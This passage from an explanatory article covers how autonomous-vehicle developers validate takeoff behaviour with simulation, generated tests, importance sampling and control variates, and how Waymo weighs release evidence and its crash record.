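If the wheel surface moves 5 centimetres per second faster than the car, the slip is 0.25% when the car travels at 20 metres per second and 100% when it travels at 5 centimetres per second. At standstill the slip formula divides by zero, so simulators have to replace it for the first moments of a takeoff, and the replacement affects how the vehicle moves. Finding out whether a particular simulator gets this wrong requires a measurement.

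Brake release and hill starts belong together. Gravity alone would roll a vehicle back 2.6 centimetres on a 6% slope if the brake let go 0.3 seconds before the motor took up the load. The claim that simulators time this handover badly is an inference. Sharma and colleagues' simple physical model had large errors, which lends the claim some support, but they did not test the model from standstill.

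Errors of a few centimetres rarely matter, but small timing errors do. The dangerous window for the child who turns back lasted only 0.4 seconds. A simulator that starts the vehicle 0.2 seconds too early or too late shifts that window by half its length, and a search program will then find the wrong worst case. A developer could record twenty real takeoffs for each slope and load, measure the time from the brake command to the first 10 centimetres of movement, and require the simulator to match the average to within 0.1 seconds. That threshold is a suggestion based on the length of the window.

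### Filters that delete the rare cases

A filter that rejects maneuvers that look unlike the recorded ones will remove many of the rare maneuvers the developer set out to add. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 10,000 generated takeoffs.

| Filter | Ordinary takeoffs kept | Rare but possible ones kept | Errors kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8,900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loose | 8,900 | 80 | 200 |
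| Strict | 8,800 | 5 | 10 |

The strict filter leaves a set that is 99.9% free of errors but nearly useless. The loose filter keeps most of the rare cases, but also more than two errors for each of them. A person should therefore review the 365 takeoffs that pass the loose filter and fail the strict one, which would take about six hours at a minute each. Physical limits can be enforced strictly, because a takeoff that exceeds the grip of its tyres is always wrong.

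The developer can also have the filter compare the parts of a maneuver with recordings instead of the whole path. In the case of the returning child, the walking speed and the time taken to turn are ordinary, and children do drop toys, but the sequence is rare. A filter that checks each part separately will accept this maneuver and still reject a child who runs backwards at 15 km/h. A filter that compares the whole path with recorded paths will probably reject both. The recordings used to check the parts have to come from people in similar circumstances, though. A child's walking speed on an empty pavement is a poor guide to how fast the same child moves when a car has just started towards it.

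## Deciding what generated tests prove before release

Generated takeoffs that pass these checks can help a developer find faults or show that the ADS handles a situation on its list. They can also help estimate how often the vehicle will crash, but that also requires knowing the exposure, meaning how often each situation occurs in real driving.

One failure is enough to prove a fault. If the simulated taxi hits a child who turns back for a toy, engineers can look for the cause without knowing how often children do this. But if 30% of the generated tests end in collisions, that doesn't show how often the taxi would crash on the road, because the search program looks for situations that cause collisions.

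To show that the ADS handles a listed situation, the developer needs a fair sample of that situation, such as the 300 staged takeoffs that rule out a failure rate of one in 100. The claim covers only what the ADS does once the situation occurs, for example when a pedestrian steps out, so it doesn't depend on exposure (how often the situation occurs). Exposure does matter when somebody has to decide whether one failure in 100 is acceptable.

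### From generated crashes to a crash rate

Suppose a generator makes a pedestrian step out in 1 of every 10 takeoffs, although this happens in only 1 of 100,000 real ones. The developer runs 10,000 generated takeoffs and gets 20 crashes, all of them with a pedestrian. Dividing 20 by 10,000 gives one crash per 500 takeoffs, so a taxi would hit somebody every few days. Importance sampling corrects for the extra pedestrians by giving each crash a weight:

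weight = chance of such a takeoff in real driving / chance in the generated set

Here the weight is (1/100,000) / (1/10) = 0.0001. The crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes, divided by the number of generated takeoffs:

20 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 0.0000002

That is 2 crashes per 10 million real takeoffs. A fleet on the road would need about 100 million takeoffs to have 20 such crashes.

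With 20 crashes, the 95% range from chance alone is about 1.2 to 3.1 per 10 million. The developer can easily narrow this range by generating more takeoffs. An error in the exposure is much worse because it carries over in full to the estimated rate, however many takeoffs are generated.

| A pedestrian really steps out in | Weight of each crash | Crashes per 10 million takeoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
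| 1 in 1 million takeoffs | 0.00001 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| 1 in 21,000 | 0.00048 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 20 |

The third row uses the upper limit for a developer that has found one such pedestrian in 100,000 recorded takeoffs.

The estimate also covers only crashes with pedestrians who step out. The other 9,000 generated takeoffs had no pedestrian and no crash, and each has a weight of about 1.1. By the rule of three, 9,000 takeoffs without a crash rule out only crash rates above one in 3,000, which is more than 1,600 times the estimate for pedestrians. A developer that reported "2 crashes per 10 million takeoffs" as the total rate would be assuming that no other kind of crash can happen.

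The weights must also account for timing. Suppose the generator places half of its pedestrians in the 0.4-second window in which braking is hardest, while only 4% of real pedestrians fall into it. Crashes in that window must then be weighted by a further factor of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. If all 20 crashes happened there, the estimate drops from 2 to 0.16 per 10 million. A search program that moves step by step towards collisions usually doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate this factor, but the developer can use the search to find the dangerous window, then draw new tests in and around it with known probabilities.

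### Teaching simulated traffic when to be dangerous

In the example, an engineer decided that pedestrians should step out more often. In traffic with many vehicles, nobody can say in advance which of thousands of small movements will lead to a crash. A program can learn this by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, but crashes in ordinary traffic are so rare that it gets almost no feedback. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) lists such sparse rewards and unsafe exploration as common weaknesses of the method.

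In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues solved the problem by cutting the uneventful moments out of the training data and joining the critical ones together. The simulated vehicles learned from recorded driving which hostile maneuver to make and when. They make these maneuvers more often than real drivers do, but the method corrects for the difference, so the estimated crash rate is still unbiased. The researchers drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated vehicles around it. They estimated that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. At the lower figure, the 272 million miles mentioned at the start would shrink to 272,000.

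The result is unbiased only with respect to the traffic model, though. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the weights and the estimated crash rate are wrong. Applying the method to takeoffs would require an equally good model of how people walk around a stationary car, and recordings contain little data for building one.

Later work has tried to choose tests more efficiently. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses dense reinforcement learning, but adapts the environment to the vehicle being tested. The speed-up depends on guessing where a vehicle is weak, so a generator that suits one ADS may waste most of its tests on another. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024) trains a model on driving data to decide which scenarios to simulate first. It directs computing power to the difficult scenarios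 and, as in importance sampling, requires the sampling to return the exposure of each type so that the final score can be weighted.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A developer usually has many simulated takeoffs and a few real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, combine the two with a statistical technique called control variates. The developer needs pairs, meaning real runs that it has also simulated, plus a large number of extra simulated runs:

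estimate = real average + β × (average of extra simulated runs − simulated average in the pairs)

Suppose a track crew measures the smallest gap between taxi and dummy in 100 takeoffs, and the average is 1.5 metres. Simulated copies of the same 100 takeoffs average 1.6 metres, and 10,000 further simulated takeoffs average 1.4. With β = 1, the estimate is 1.5 + (1.4 − 1.6) = 1.3 metres. The simulator overstates the gap by 10 centimetres, but this error cancels out in the subtraction. The formula also corrects for the 100 track takeoffs being easier than average.

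The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the real results / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (n + k))

For the example with 100 pairs and 10,000 extra runs, this gives:

| Correlation | Track runs that would be equally precise |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 505 |
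| 0.99 | 3,378 |

Only the correlation between simulated and real results matters, so a simulator that is always wrong by the same amount does no harm. Running millions more takeoffs in a simulator that correlates poorly with reality adds almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 pairs of real and simulated runs and 781 extra simulated runs, they matched the precision of 807 real drives. Their simulator rebuilds a recorded scene from the sensor data, and the same driving policy produced both results, so a close match is unsurprising. It doesn't show that real and simulated results would correlate as strongly in a scene nobody has driven.

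Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot, where it gave practically no benefit because the simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. They then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching this precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 training pairs. With those included, the method needs 195 pairs to match the precision of 200 real tests.

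Control variates help little with crash rates. If a vehicle crashes in 2 of 10 million takeoffs, neither the 100 track runs nor their simulated copies will contain a crash, so there is no correlation to calculate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages, which can hide rare disasters. They also assume that the tests are a random sample of real driving, but developers prefer to collect dangerous scenes. The researchers suggest treating that preference as a form of importance sampling. Until someone develops that approach, a developer can use control variates for the average gap or reaction time and importance sampling for crashes.

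### The argument over generated tests

The main argument for generated tests is that dangerous situations are rare. Plus (2025), which develops automated trucks, calls proving a system safe across rare and unpredictable events the ultimate challenge, and considers situations that are both unknown and unsafe the hardest. Philip Koopman, who criticised both Cruise takeoffs, agrees that a generator can produce known rare events on demand. But in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that even with a perfect simulator, engineers still have to know what to simulate. In their view, simulation does not reduce the number of road miles needed to observe rare events, and only allows ordinary cars to collect many of those miles. They are right about unknown situations, and collecting data with ordinary cars suits takeoffs well, since any car with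 a camera low on the bumper can record how people behave around it.

No one seriously disputes that simulation also reduces danger and cost. Koopman and colleagues list less risk to the public and lower cost per mile among its advantages.

However, the low cost of simulation makes it easy to accumulate impressive totals. In an early application to operate driverless vehicles, Waymo cited more than a billion simulated miles a year alongside 5 million on public roads. Sifakis's objection applies to any such total published without a description of the situations it covers. If a vehicle took off twice per mile and a pedestrian stepped out in one of every 100,000 takeoffs, a billion miles would include 20,000 such encounters. Counting those encounters would give a developer much better evidence than counting miles.

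Repeatability is a more contested advantage. Running the same simulated takeoff with the old and new software is the best way to find out whether an update has broken something. But Koopman and colleagues warn of the "pesticide paradox", in which software that has been repaired until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Suppose the ADS fails 6 of 300 takeoffs, engineers fix the causes, and it then passes all 300. This shows that the six cases are fixed, but no longer that the failure rate is below one in 100. To show that, the ADS must pass 300 takeoffs that the engineers have never worked with. Generators make it easy to produce these, so the paradox is an argument against reusing tests rather than against generating them.

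A harder objection is that a generator's training data has gaps. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. It can be an unusual combination of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign, but a car should drive on after stopping for the first and stay stopped for the second. Each edge case is unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk matters. Koopman is writing about driving software, but a traffic model trained on the same recordings will have the same gaps and will rarely generate the situations that would expose them.

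The best reply is that not every generator learns from driving recordings. Engineers and language models can both suggest situations that no recording contains, though nobody knows how many they still miss. Koopman expects that developers will never catch all edge cases.

Koopman also doubts that more training data always fixes a fault, and cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo train its taxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems trained as a single network are harder to correct. A developer that trains its taxis on generated school bus scenarios therefore still has to test whether they stop for school buses afterward.

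Testing an ADS with the same model that supplied its training data would be a mistake, though a tempting one because suppliers offer tools for both purposes. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, observes that Nvidia promotes its simulation tools for validation but concentrates on supplying training data. If simulated children never turn back after crossing the road, an ADS trained in that simulator can learn to ignore them, and no test in the same simulator will reveal the error. The developer can avoid this problem by using a separate test generator, built by other people from other data, and by running track tests in which a dummy turns back. The two generators may still share errors if both learned from the same public datasets.

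Not knowing how often the tested situations occur in real traffic rules out only claims about crash rates. Koopman and colleagues note that developers intentionally simulate rare situations more often than they occur, which makes it more pressing to show that the set is representative. A developer can respond by using an upper limit on how often vehicles meet these situations instead of a best guess, and by measuring the actual frequency during a small, closely watched release.

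Koopman proposes making vehicles recognise when they cannot handle a situation. Companies already rely on remote staff for unfamiliar situations. For this to be safe, the vehicle has to ask for help when it needs it, and the person who answers needs an accurate picture, enough time and the means to act. People will also make mistakes that the vehicle cannot detect. In Cruise's second takeoff, this process failed at the first step because the car set off before anyone had connected. Generated tests suit the vehicle's part of the task. A developer could create 1,000 strange situations in front of a stopped taxi and count how often it remains stationary and asks for help. The developer would not need to foresee the exact situations the taxi will meet on the street.

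### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo has given the most detailed public account of how a company weighs such evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge each candidate release. Absence of unreasonable risk is the industry's usual definition of safety, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds the same notion in EU law and UN Regulation 157. Generated tests can contribute to seven of the criteria. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the guidelines do not sort evidence this way.

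| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What generated tests can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by others, compared with the reference driver | Evidence that the ADS handles listed situations |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | A crash rate, if the exposure is known |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, then violations per mile or successes per encounter | Evidence on listed situations, such as a stopped school bus |
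| Vulnerable road users | Notable events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Cases for people to review |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable situations with a high risk of injury, and the rate at which new ones turn up | New faults and new situations |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs from road and virtual tests, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause | New faults |
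| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles | A check that the taxi still moves off when it should |

The other five cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, the verification of requirements, the management of known risks, and monitoring in service.

Waymo predicts its collision rate by combining collisions and near misses from its test drives and past operations with simulations of how those events would have turned out otherwise. Because the events come from miles Waymo has driven, they occur at roughly their natural frequency. This largely avoids the problem of unknown exposure, but the estimate contains few of the rare cases that only a generator would produce. The high-severity criterion partly makes up for this. Its rate of newly discovered situations resembles the Good-Turing estimate, although Waymo describes its assessment of unknown situations as qualitative.

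Favarò and colleagues do not combine the criteria into one number, because they consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked or restricted releases. A separate team writes the safety case, to reduce the risk that people confirm their own work, and another internal reviewer checks it.

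The Safety Board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding some operating conditions, introducing the software gradually, capping the total mileage and dividing that mileage among the cities. For takeoffs, these restrictions are a good way to handle uncertain exposure. For example, the developer that estimated 2 crashes per 10 million takeoffs could initially allow only 100,000 miles, or about 200,000 takeoffs.

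| If a pedestrian steps out in | Pedestrians met in 100,000 miles | Expected crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 takeoffs | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 takeoffs | 20 | 0.4 |

The developer will probably discover a tenfold error in its exposure estimate before anyone is hit, if the taxi's sensors detect the pedestrians. It can then correct the weights and decide whether to continue. If a search also finds that the taxi stops too late on steep, wet streets, the developer can exclude those streets in rain until engineers fix the fault.

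The weakness of the guidelines is that they contain no numbers. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason for not proposing a common standard, but Waymo has internal targets for every release, and without seeing them an outsider can't tell whether a bad result for takeoffs would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues also call the criteria insufficient by themselves, because these depend on other company processes that the paper does not describe.

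### What the crash record adds after release

After a release, Waymo compares its predictions with what happens on the road. In 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and the true expected number was 9, that would be about 85% fewer than for human drivers.

Until recently, nearly all of this analysis came from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of Waymo's safety record who concedes that outside analysis would be more credible but says nobody else had done it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, now provides an outside analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024.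 It counts only the 64 crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The independent result is close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for injury crashes, which is the best reason to believe Waymo's figure. But results vary widely by city. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The city figures count all reportable crashes, including those with only property damage, so they don't contradict Waymo's larger reductions for injuries.

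IIHS found that human drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40% less often than other people's, according to Smart Cities Dive. So far, then, hesitant taxis have not attracted many more rear-end collisions, as some feared. Rear-end collisions still account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of roughly 183, and neither source has a separate count of those that happened at a green light.

Critics have several objections to how Waymo uses the record. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This is the difference between the injury crashes expected of human drivers and those that happened. It is a best estimate, so "at least" is too strong. Waymo also raises its human benchmark because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with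 82%.

Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, argue that it will take hundreds of millions more miles to know whether robotaxis save lives. Waymo agrees, but only about deaths. Yoshida and Koopman also question the baseline, since the average human driver includes people in old cars. Waymo answers this well with a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared 25 million driverless miles with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Another objection is that Waymo's taxis sometimes drive empty, with no one inside to injure. Waymo replies that crashes that deployed an airbag, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

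The objection about software is harder to answer because major changes tend to invalidate earlier miles, as Yoshida and Koopman point out. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats lower rates of severe harm as only a starting point. Waymo has had one pedestrian-injury crash per 39 million miles, so the expected number for a release in service for four weeks (16 million miles) is about 0.4. An update that doubled the danger to pedestrians would raise that to 0.8, a difference nobody could notice. Scanlon also describes a natural delay between deploying a new technology and first analyzing its crash record. A regulator that relied on the record alone would learn about a bad takeoff update long after Waymo had replaced it.

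Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and adds that they would not apply to other developers even if they were true. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. A developer with a new ADS therefore cannot cite Waymo's results in its safety case, even if the vehicles look similar.

Crash rates also leave out much of what people mean by safety. Yoshida and Koopman want careful and competent drivers, and a taxi that passes a stopped school bus has not been careful, even if it hits no one. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents that Austin logged between July 2023 and June 2026. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds regulatory, legal and ethical questions to the engineering ones. Favarò and colleagues call the choice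 between crash statistics and good behavior in single events a false one, and their criteria include both. Waymo and its critics largely agree in principle that crash rates are not enough, but they dispute whether outsiders should simply trust the company to apply its criteria.

A developer could help show what its generated tests prove by publishing predictions before a release. These would state how many pedestrians it expects to step out per million takeoffs, how often its vehicles will brake hard for them, and how many they will hit. The invented estimate of 2 crashes per 10 million takeoffs would mean about 109 collisions over Waymo's mileage, far more than its 7 pedestrian injuries, so either such encounters are much less dangerous in reality or most of the collisions would injure nobody. Crashes are too rare to test a prediction for one release within weeks, but hard braking and close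 encounters at takeoff are common enough that a developer could compare them with the forecast from its generated tests after the first 100,000 miles.
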